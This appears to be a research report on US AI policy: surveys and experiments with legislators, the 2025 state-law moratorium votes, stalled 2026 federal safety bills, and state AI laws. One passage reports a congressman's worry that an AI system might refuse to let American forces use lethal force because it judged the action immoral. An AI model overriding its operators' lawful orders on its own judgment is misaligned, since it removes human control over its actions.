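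Rich and middle-income voters probably want the same thing on AI rules, since even the high earners in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment leaned towards safety. A contest between the two groups is therefore unlikely to explain what Congress does about AI. Gilens and Page found that business groups have considerable influence of their own, which makes them a more plausible rival to voters.

In their data, when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time, because American institutions give opponents many chances to block a proposal. Gallup's finding that 80 percent of the public favors keeping safety rules is therefore weak grounds for predicting a federal safety law. The same obstacles protect state laws, because preemption is also a change that must pass both chambers, while its opponents need to stop it in only one.

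Campaign donations may do more to get donors meetings with officials than to change lawmakers' votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 article by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, describes an experiment on access in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the people due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the attendees were donors.

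If that holds for AI, companies, their executives and wealthy people who fund AI safety campaigns will get more time with senior staff than the average worried parent. However, the experiment measured only access to meetings, not whether members then voted as their visitors wished. It also covered ordinary donors, not super PACs.

### The e-mail experiment

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the only large field experiment on legislators and AI, which took place in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to e-mail all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six versions at random. Every version included an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

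The messages varied in format and topic. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Messages of both types covered either the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. A comparison group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

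Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the basic e-mail, and expert information did about as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had engaged with the basic e-mail, about 13 would have engaged with a story.

In both parties, the competition messages raised engagement, but no more than the ethics messages did. This is surprising if one expects Republican legislators to respond to China and ignore discrimination. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the AI race argument, though, because the competition messages combined economics with geopolitics. The comparison e-mail also contained nothing about AI policy, so any substantive message might have drawn more engagement.

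Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. By December 2026 most legislators will have dealt with AI bills, and many have heard the argument about a race with China dozens of times, so a similar e-mail would probably interest them less.

### Tweets about competition

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million tweets by the public with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the tweets by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether a rise in tweeting by the public was associated with a rise in tweeting by Congress.

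In weeks when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than normal, members of Congress posted about it 22 percent more than usual. The increase was 20 percent for tweets about innovation and about 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tweets about international competition. Schiff suggests that on geopolitical questions members may listen to military and foreign policy experts rather than the public.

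That would fit the account in which legislators defer to security agencies, and it resembles what Miller and Stokes found on foreign policy. But members of Congress tweeted about competition only 187 times in the whole period, a little more than once a week, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest effect. People who tweet about AI also don't represent the public well, since many work in technology. And Schiff didn't measure what experts told Congress, so it is a guess that experts, rather than the public, influenced legislators.

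Competition came up in about 13 percent of Congress's tweets on AI, compared with 4 percent of the public's. Congress's share rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. The argument that AI is a race seems to have spread through Congress largely without pressure from voters.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) analyses a survey that Schiff and Schiff ran in the winter of 2021–22 to follow up their experiment. They e-mailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part. About 65 percent of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

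About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The rest agreed that the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks manageable. Democrats and Republicans again gave similar answers, with 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans choosing the first statement.

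The parties disagreed more about methods. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's expertise in AI. With around 40 Democrats and 80 Republicans in the sample, chance could produce a gap of 18 points. These two differences are therefore probably real, but the six-point gap over risks is too small to distinguish from chance.

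Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed most about using AI in weapons and policing. Sixty-five percent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 percent. Legislators who agreed about AI in general split by party over its use for force. Framing AI as a race with China moves the discussion toward the use of force, so it may make agreement between the parties harder to reach, even though both use that framing.

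One question came very close to posing a trade-off about the race. Legislators were asked which was more pressing, keeping the United States the global leader in AI or making sure that AI respects human rights and ethical values. The article doesn't report how the answers split, but in its statistical analysis of 91 legislators who answered twelve of the questions, preferences between innovation and ethics were only weakly related to party.

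Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators whom policymakers should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On national security and economic competitiveness, both parties ranked academics and think tanks third on average out of the seven options. The options included the federal government as a whole but neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies, so the survey can't show whether legislators defer to security officials in particular.

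Only about 2 percent of legislators responded to the voluntary survey, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The survey is useful as a record of what some legislators thought before their party leaders told them what position to take.

### The Republican shift among local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of elected officials from counties, towns and townships. It had 524 respondents in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose in both parties.

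| Officials who thought AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 25-point rise among Republicans halved the gap between the parties, from 32 points to 16. Even if only 200 Republicans answered each time, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about ten points. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022 they were about evenly divided on whether it would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55 percent expected it to be bad and 22 percent good.

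These Republicans changed their minds while Joe Biden was president and before Trump had made opposition to AI rules a party position. The survey shows that Republican officials had no fixed objection to regulating AI. Their opinion moved 25 points in a year and could have moved back since, but no later wave of the survey shows whether it did.

On specific policies, 72 percent supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 80 percent wanted stricter data privacy. The officials were least certain about international affairs. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts or the chance of a war between great powers. More than half (52 percent) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. Officials who have strong views on surveillance but don't know how AI will affect war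 might be especially likely to accept confident claims about China.

Local officials don't vote on preemption or on safety tests for frontier models, and 57 percent of those surveyed thought it unlikely that they would have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers had no consequences for them. But some of them will run for the state legislature or Congress, and Hatz and colleagues note that rules in Seattle influenced Washington's state law.

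### Members of Congress and their staff

There is less evidence from Congress itself. In early 2026, CNCT Capitol Pulse, which surveys congressional aides, found that 57 percent of respondents wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI regulation. HillFaith's *Hill Staff Views* reports almost identical support in the two parties, with 57.5 percent of Republican aides and 57 percent of Democratic aides choosing this option. The Institute for Family Studies presented the result as support for a decentralised approach.

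The near-identical figures are striking because the White House was pressing Congress at the time to override state laws. The wording partly explains them, because few people will reject an option described as a reasonable combination. An aide who wanted federal law to cover AI models and state law to cover their use, roughly the split Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June, could choose it as readily as one who wanted states to stay in charge. Aides also don't vote on legislation, and those who answered may differ from the rest of the 12,000 or so on Capitol Hill.

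Members of Congress voiced their fears about AI at a subcommittee roundtable in April 2026. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential". Their worries varied widely. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to make pornographic images of real people with AI. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. McGuire's worry could lead him to support rules that make military AI more obedient, which differ greatly from the safety tests that most campaigners have in mind.

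### Between an answer and a vote

None of the surveys or experiments on AI recorded how legislators voted. A legislator who clicks on an e-mail about competition with China may agree with it, want to rebut it or just be curious. A message can even attract attention while reducing support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories, the kind of message advocates usually recommend, could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

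Stated attitudes have a different weakness because they are answers to general questions, while legislators vote on specific bills with costs, sponsors and opponents. In the state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied, bipartisan support held up best for transparency requirements and weakened when bills addressed racial discrimination or placed heavier duties on business. They suggest that early agreement on mild rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw the rules as a first step and Republicans saw them as a way to avoid stricter ones.

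Adam Zelizer ran a field experiment to test whether briefings change legislators' positions on real bills. He explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare support for the same bill among members who had and hadn't been briefed on it. The briefings changed some legislators' positions.

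If briefings have that much effect, it matters who gives them, and many offices depend on outsiders to explain AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says there is a shortage of technical talent "especially on the right". A Republican office with nobody who understands AI may get its first explanation of a safety bill from a company the bill would regulate, or from a group campaigning for it. Researchers could repeat Zelizer's experiment with AI bills, giving some legislators a briefing that includes the race argument and others the same briefing without it, and compare their votes.

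Researchers can also use state referendums to compare legislators' votes with their constituents' views. Twenty-three states let citizens collect signatures to force a public vote on a law the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka (2025) used such referendums to compare 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws in 10 states, with the majority view in each legislator's district. If a state AI law went to a referendum, researchers could make the same comparison without relying on polls or their wording. Citizens mostly challenge laws that many people dislike, though, so the comparison would probably make legislators look less representative than they usually are.

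## Votes in Congress

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, which the House had passed with the moratorium in it forty days earlier. Polls had found that most voters opposed the moratorium, but their views can't have changed enough between the two votes to explain most of the difference. The Senate vote is therefore weaker evidence that legislators follow public opinion than it appears.

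### The House vote of May 2025

The moratorium was one clause in a bill that dealt mainly with taxes, energy and immigration. Republicans used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill, which included the moratorium, by 30 votes to 24 along party lines.

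On 22 May the full House passed the bill by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present". Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, who both objected to the size of the deficit and not to anything related to AI.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then objected to a clause in the bill she had voted for. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," she wrote on X, as quoted by PolitiFact. At a House AI hearing she chaired on 5 June, she said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk. If she had voted no, the bill would have failed 214 to 215, though Republican leaders would probably have dropped the clause to win her vote.

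Greene could have known about the moratorium, because 40 state attorneys general from both parties had sent Congress a letter opposing it six days before the vote. But few members read all of a bill about a thousand pages long, and hers was probably an honest mistake. Either way, her vote in May doesn't show what she thought of state AI laws. The same is true of Republicans who knew about the clause and disliked it, but not enough to defeat the president's main bill.

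### How 99 senators came to agree

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states which regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Reconciliation bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws might not have qualified. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the clause would undermine state laws protecting children and privacy. She and Cruz then agreed on a compromise, which Inside Privacy describes as a five-year pause with exemptions for certain state laws. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise was gaining momentum until Blackburn withdrew.

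Blackburn said the new wording could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Creators are an important constituency in Tennessee, which has a music industry centred on Nashville. In 2024 the state passed the ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. She was therefore defending a state law that an organised local industry wanted, and pressure from one industry is a narrower kind of constituency influence than majority opinion in a poll.

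Blackburn's withdrawal mattered because the Senate's 47 Democrats were united against the clause and needed only four of the 53 Republicans to remove it. She and fellow Republican Susan Collins sponsored the amendment to remove it, along with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and Republican Josh Hawley had already promised to oppose the clause. Once it was clearly going to lose, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep it and could expect attack ads if they did.

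Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. In remarks reported by The Hill and quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he admitted that many senators wanted to avoid voting on the issue. He also said Trump had supported the five-year deal. The 99 votes for removal therefore include an unknown number from senators who had been ready to accept a five-year moratorium that same day.

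Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had announced his retirement two days earlier, cast the only vote to keep the clause. This fits the explanation that voters influenced the result, since he no longer had to win reelection. But other retiring senators, including Mitch McConnell, voted to remove it, and Tillis opposed the budget bill as a whole, so he may have had other reasons.

### Who lobbied on the moratorium

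State officials from both parties were among the moratorium's main opponents. Besides the 40 attorneys general, more than half of the country's Republican governors (17), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. State officials had a reason to object whatever their voters thought, since the moratorium would have taken away their power. Their support still helps a senator who wants to defy the president, because a Republican who sides with a Republican governor can't easily be accused of helping Democrats.

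Child-safety and consumer groups, including Common Sense Media's coalition, also opposed the moratorium. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) describes members calling their senators. The technology industry was divided. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in the New York Times.

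When the compromise collapsed, Cruz listed those who had "hated the moratorium". According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, the list included China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, but not the Republican governors and attorneys general who also opposed it. Cruz was using the race argument to suggest that the moratorium's opponents were on China's side. Every senator except Tillis still voted against the moratorium.

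This episode suggests that large technology companies cannot get whatever they want from Congress. It is weaker evidence about how much influence they have, because their side nearly won. The House had passed a ten-year ban, and Cruz's five-year version failed only after one senator changed her mind.

### What a regression could find

A researcher who wanted to test whether senators followed voters might run a regression, which fits a line to the relationship between opinion in each state and how its senators voted. Let *x* be the percentage of voters in a senator's state who oppose the moratorium. Let *y* be 1 if the senator voted to remove it and 0 otherwise. The slope of the line is

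b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all 100 senators. The slope shows how much more likely a senator is to vote for removal when opposition at home is one point higher.

In the actual vote, *y* is 1 for every senator except Tillis, so the numerator reduces to x̄ minus the figure for North Carolina. If state opinion has a standard deviation of 5 points, the denominator is 100 × 25 = 2,500.

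- If North Carolina is average, the slope is 0.
- If opposition there is 5 points below average, the slope is 5 ÷ 2,500 = 0.002, so each extra point of opposition raises the chance of a vote for removal by 0.2 percentage points.
- If opposition there is 5 points above average, the slope is −0.2 percentage points, and senators seem to defy their voters.

The standard error is about 0.2 points in all three cases, so none of these slopes is distinguishable from the others or from zero. The whole result depends on opinion in one state. North Carolina's other senator, Ted Budd, represents the same voters as Tillis but voted the other way.

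A party-line vote has plenty of variation but can be more misleading. Suppose that all 47 Democrats had voted to remove the moratorium and all 53 Republicans to keep it, only because their leaders told them to, and that opposition averages 62 percent in the Democrats' states and 56 percent in the Republicans', with a standard deviation of 4 points within each party. In the regression, each extra point of opposition would then appear to raise the chance of a vote for removal by about 6 percentage points. That would look like strong responsiveness, even though none of the senators had considered public opinion.

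Comparing senators only with others in their party would fix this error. The slope would fall to zero, because the senators in each party all voted alike. But this would also overstate the case against voter influence, since voters chose which party to send to Washington.

Measuring responsiveness requires a vote that splits a party. Suppose 25 Republican senators come from states where opposition averages 52 percent and 28 from states where it averages 60 percent. If 10 of the first group and 21 of the second voted for removal, the shares would be 40 and 75 percent. Party membership couldn't explain that gap, though another difference between the two groups of states might, such as how many people work in technology. A vote on the Cruz–Blackburn compromise could have split Republicans this way, but Cruz withdrew the proposal.

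### Preemption after the moratorium

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws, using the annual defence bill, which members are reluctant to oppose. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he was considering this, and Trump publicly urged Congress to use that bill or pass a separate one. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed the idea in a letter. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

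The clause never came to a vote, so there is no record of which members would have supported it. The defence bill was a harder route than the budget bill because it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore at least seven Democrats. Republican governors and several Republican members of Congress also objected, so both parties contributed to the failure. The president's public demand and the support of House leaders weren't enough to pass the clause.

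Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft offered Democrats safety requirements for large developers in return for preemption of state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats released it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

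Safety groups still attacked the draft bill. Roll Call reported that, days before the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation had begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify preempting state laws.

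Sponsorship seems a better measure than roll calls because members choose whether to sign and most don't. But the bill Trahan signed on to would both create federal safety duties that most voters want and override state laws that most voters would keep, so a researcher could reasonably count her as following or defying public opinion. A bill with only one of these provisions would give a clearer test.

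### Safety bills without votes in September 2026

When warnings from AI researchers and executives dominated the news in September 2026, members of both parties called for safeguards, but Congress was about to leave to campaign. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described several bipartisan bills that lacked the support to reach the floor.

| Sponsors or negotiators | Main provision |
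|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), House | Published safety frameworks, with three years of preemption |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) and Ted Lieu (D), House | A "kill switch" for powerful models, and federal power to order shutdowns |
| Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D), Senate | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Cruz (R), John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), Senate | A bill on catastrophic risk, still under negotiation |

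The pairs show that members of both parties are willing to sponsor safety rules, but not that the parties as a whole agree. Sponsors look for a partner from the other party to make a bill seem bipartisan, and they need only one.

Speaker Mike Johnson rejected legislation, saying companies could regulate themselves. He said Congress couldn't impose a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China". The four measures would have required companies to test models, publish safety plans or be able to shut their systems down, and none would have stopped AI development. The argument about losing to China is strongest against a pause, but Johnson used it to dismiss much milder rules.

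Senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which skips the vote if nobody objects. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried this on 29 September with a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted Congress to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

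One objection is enough to stop such a request, so only Cruz's objection is on record. Any of the other 52 Republicans might have agreed with him or been relieved to avoid a vote. Hawley wrote in the Washington Post that same day that testing before release should be mandatory. This suggests that a roll call would have split the Republicans, which is the kind of vote researchers need.

The negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as "frustrated" that the committee could not act before the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft under discussion in the Senate. It would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government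 block unsafe models. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, had said she opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

Preemption therefore divides people who agree about safety. Republicans who want preemption can also offer federal safety rules in exchange for it. Members who want safety rules may vote against such a bill because it would override state laws, so a simple count of votes for "the AI safety bill" would misclassify them as opponents of such rules.

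### The data-centre bill

Congress did vote on one AI issue that September, electricity. Data centres need so much power that utilities often have to upgrade the grid, and may charge households for part of the cost. A University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people in late August found that 65 percent would oppose an AI data centre in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats.

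Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored a bill telling states to consider making data centres pay for these upgrades. A House committee approved it 52 to 0, and the House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September. Three Democrats, Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, voted against it. Evans and Castor were both among their parties' most vulnerable members. The bill had seven Democratic co-sponsors and 35 Republican ones, many of whom were in competitive races, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

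This is the best evidence in the congressional record that voters influence legislators. Voters cared about an issue that affected their household bills, members in close races took the lead on it, and the House acted within months. Frontier-model safety had wide support in polls but less effect on how people voted, and no safety bill got that far.

The House's response to voters was modest, however. States would only have to consider the bill's standards and could reject them. Michael Gold (2026), in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*, noted that Congress can't force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. He also reported that some House Republicans pointed to the bill when asked about AI safety, although it did not address the subject. Members seem to have responded to voters' anger with the least demanding measure they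 could mention in a campaign.

Supporters of the bill also used competition with China as an argument for protecting consumers. Evans told the House that America needed data centres to stay competitive with China. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, warned senators that if people blamed data centres for rising bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground", as Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reported. On this reasoning, some rules help America compete by keeping the public from turning against the industry.

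Husted tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 17 September. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because its standards were voluntary. Heinrich asked for consent to pass his own bill, which had mandatory standards, and Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected. On 30 September the Senate voted 57–43 to take up the House bill, three short of the 60 needed.

Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats who voted for the bill: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. All 53 Republicans also voted for it, and the other 43 Democrats voted against it.

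State opinion explains some of the four crossover votes but not all. Both Georgia senators crossed over, although only Ossoff was up for election that November. But Hassan's and Klobuchar's fellow Democrats, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Tina Smith of Minnesota, voted no. Two senators from the same state and party have the same voters, so opinion at home can't account for the difference between them. Their electoral prospects might, since Shaheen and Smith were retiring, while Klobuchar was running for governor and Hassan could expect to face voters again in 2028. With only two such pairs, this could easily be a coincidence.

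Deciding which side followed public opinion is also hard. Thune said Democrats had blocked protection for households in order to deny Republicans a win before the election. Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law requiring data centres to pay. A voter angry about electricity bills could want a weak law now or a strong one later, so senators on both sides could claim to be following public opinion.

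| Date | Measure | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | House passes budget bill with moratorium | 215–214, one "present" | All yes votes Republican; two Republicans against |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes moratorium | 99–1 | One Republican against |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | No vote | None recorded |
| 16 September 2026 | House passes data-centre bill | 417–3 | Three Democrats against |
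| 29 September 2026 | Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Blocked by Cruz | None recorded |
| 30 September 2026 | Senate motion to take up data-centre bill | 57–43, 60 needed | 53 Republicans and four Democrats for; 43 Democrats against |

### Did party leaders decide?

The data-centre bill is the strongest argument that party influences votes. Within two weeks, all but three House Democrats who voted supported the bill, and all but four Senate Democrats voted against taking it up. The two groups represent many of the same people, and public opinion can't have changed much in that time, so the difference must come from the chambers themselves.

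The rules of each chamber may help explain why House and Senate Democrats voted differently. Senate Democrats could block the bill and hope to trade their votes for a stronger one. House Democrats could only have delayed it, because Republican leaders could have brought it back under a procedure that needs a simple majority. Voting no would have achieved little and given their opponents an attack advertisement. Credit for the bill may also have mattered, since in the House it went partly to Castor, a vulnerable Democrat, while in the Senate it would have gone to Husted, whose seat Democrats hoped to win. This fits Frances Lee's argument in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that senators often divide by party because each side wants to beat the other, even where their principles don't conflict.

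Leaders also decide which bills get a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House rarely loses a final vote because its leaders keep bills that would split it off the floor. The AI safety bills of September 2026 fit this argument well. They would probably have divided Republicans, Trump opposed them, and Johnson didn't commit to any legislation. Thune was negotiating a bill himself, but his deputy John Barrasso didn't expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

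Agreement within a party doesn't prove that its leaders imposed it. In "Where's the Party?" (1993), Keith Krehbiel pointed out that members may vote together because they already agree, which is often why they joined the same party. A Republican who dislikes regulation would have opposed Warner's bill without any pressure from Trump. To show that leaders matter, a researcher would need to know how members would have voted on their own, which nobody can observe directly.

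The failures of preemption are better evidence against the leaders' account. Trump, Johnson, Scalise and Cruz all supported it, but it failed twice in six months while Republicans controlled both chambers. In July 2025 a handful of senators defied the president, and then the rest of their party, including its leaders, followed them. Tillis rejected Trump's description of the AI warnings as a "hoax", and Hawley kept writing safety bills. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that although Democrats generally preferred heavier rules, lawmakers differed widely within both parties.

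Leaders seem to be much better at stopping AI legislation than at passing it. Because it is hard to get any change through Congress, Republican leaders failed to override state AI laws in 2025, and AI companies avoided federal safety rules in 2026. This difficulty could explain both results without any influence from voters, although opposition from constituents and governors probably made it easier for the few Republican rebels to hold out.

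The change of majority in January 2027 will provide a better test, because Democratic leaders will choose which bills reach the floor while public opinion on AI will probably be much the same as it was in the autumn. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), a Lawfare article, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so few new members can claim that voters sent them to regulate it. If safety bills that never got a vote in 2026 reach the floor in 2027, the most likely reason will be control of the agenda. The roll calls could then show how Republicans from states with different opinions vote when their leaders can no longer prevent a vote, which the unanimous-consent requests did not show.

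## State AI bills

Congress held only a handful of votes on AI in 2025 and 2026, while state legislatures enacted more than a hundred AI laws each year. Some states have Democratic governments, some Republican and some divided, so researchers have a better chance of finding state lawmakers who face different voters, companies and party leaders. But only a few of the new laws deal with the safety of frontier models.

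### How many bills, and about what

According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, almost twice the 634 of the year before. They enacted 144, up from 99, so the share that became law fell from about 16 percent to 12 percent. Of the 144 laws:

- 67 restricted particular uses of AI, mostly deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of real people
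- 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI
- 27 imposed no duties on anyone, and typically set up a study group or allowed tests of driverless cars
- 22 applied only to the government's own use of AI.

Only two of the 1,208 state AI bills, in California and New York, became laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety plans. TechNet's pollsters correctly told voters that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills, but most of those bills would not have burdened companies that train large models.

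Totals also depend on the definition of an AI bill. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues' *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, from New York University, counted 159 AI laws for the same year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found 210, of which 20 passed.

In 2026 lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). By 1 July they had enacted 109, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found surprisingly little difference between the parties. About 61 percent of states with a Republican trifecta (one party holding the governorship and both chambers) had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of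 states with a Democratic one. Those percentages are consistent with 14 of 23 Republican states and 11 of 16 Democratic ones, in which case two more Republican states would have closed the gap.

Democrats introduce more AI bills than Republicans. PYMNTS, citing data from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, reported 173 Democratic bills and 84 Republican ones in the first half of 2025. But the parties increasingly pass laws on the same subjects. The most popular subject of 2026 was companion chatbots, which are built to act as a friend or partner. Eight states where Republicans control the governorship and legislature passed laws on them, as did six where Democrats do. These laws usually require safeguards against self-harm and a warning that the chatbot isn't human. Both parties also restricted health insurers' use of AI.

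Frontier models are an exception. Illinois was the only state to pass a new frontier safety law in the first half of 2026, and Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York approach, whistleblower protection. Colorado legislators scaled back their algorithmic discrimination act.

### Whether the executive order slowed the states

Between 1 January and 1 July 2026, 29 states enacted an AI law, ten fewer than in the same period of 2025. Federal pressure, including Trump's December 2025 order, may well have contributed, as Brennen suggests. But Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten. Several other states have shorter sessions in those years.

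States without a new AI law had more broadband money at stake on average ($921 million) than states with one ($742 million), which is weak evidence that Trump's threat to withhold the money worked. The evidence is weak because a single new law in California, which still had bills pending, would reverse the difference, to an average of $874 million for states with a new law and $780 million for states without one.

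Trump's order may have changed what states legislated about. Its preemption plan exempted child-safety laws, and legislators of both parties were most active on child safety. However, Brennen and colleagues had predicted a focus on AI and children before Trump signed the order, so it may only have reinforced a trend.

### Studies of what predicts a law or a vote

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete study of individual votes. It covers more than 1,700 votes by state legislators on 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022, and separates bills that protected consumers from other bills, most of which promoted economic growth. Democrats and liberals were more likely than Republicans and conservatives to vote for consumer protection. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology clearly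 predicted votes. Votes on AI were at first less partisan than the average vote, but by 2022 they were more partisan.

Parinandi and colleagues also examined which states adopted AI laws. Adoption was less likely when unemployment or inflation was high, and they suspect legislators didn't want to seem indifferent to jobs. Trump's share of the vote, the study's closest proxy for voters' outlook, didn't predict adoption, though states that voted more heavily for him introduced fewer bills.

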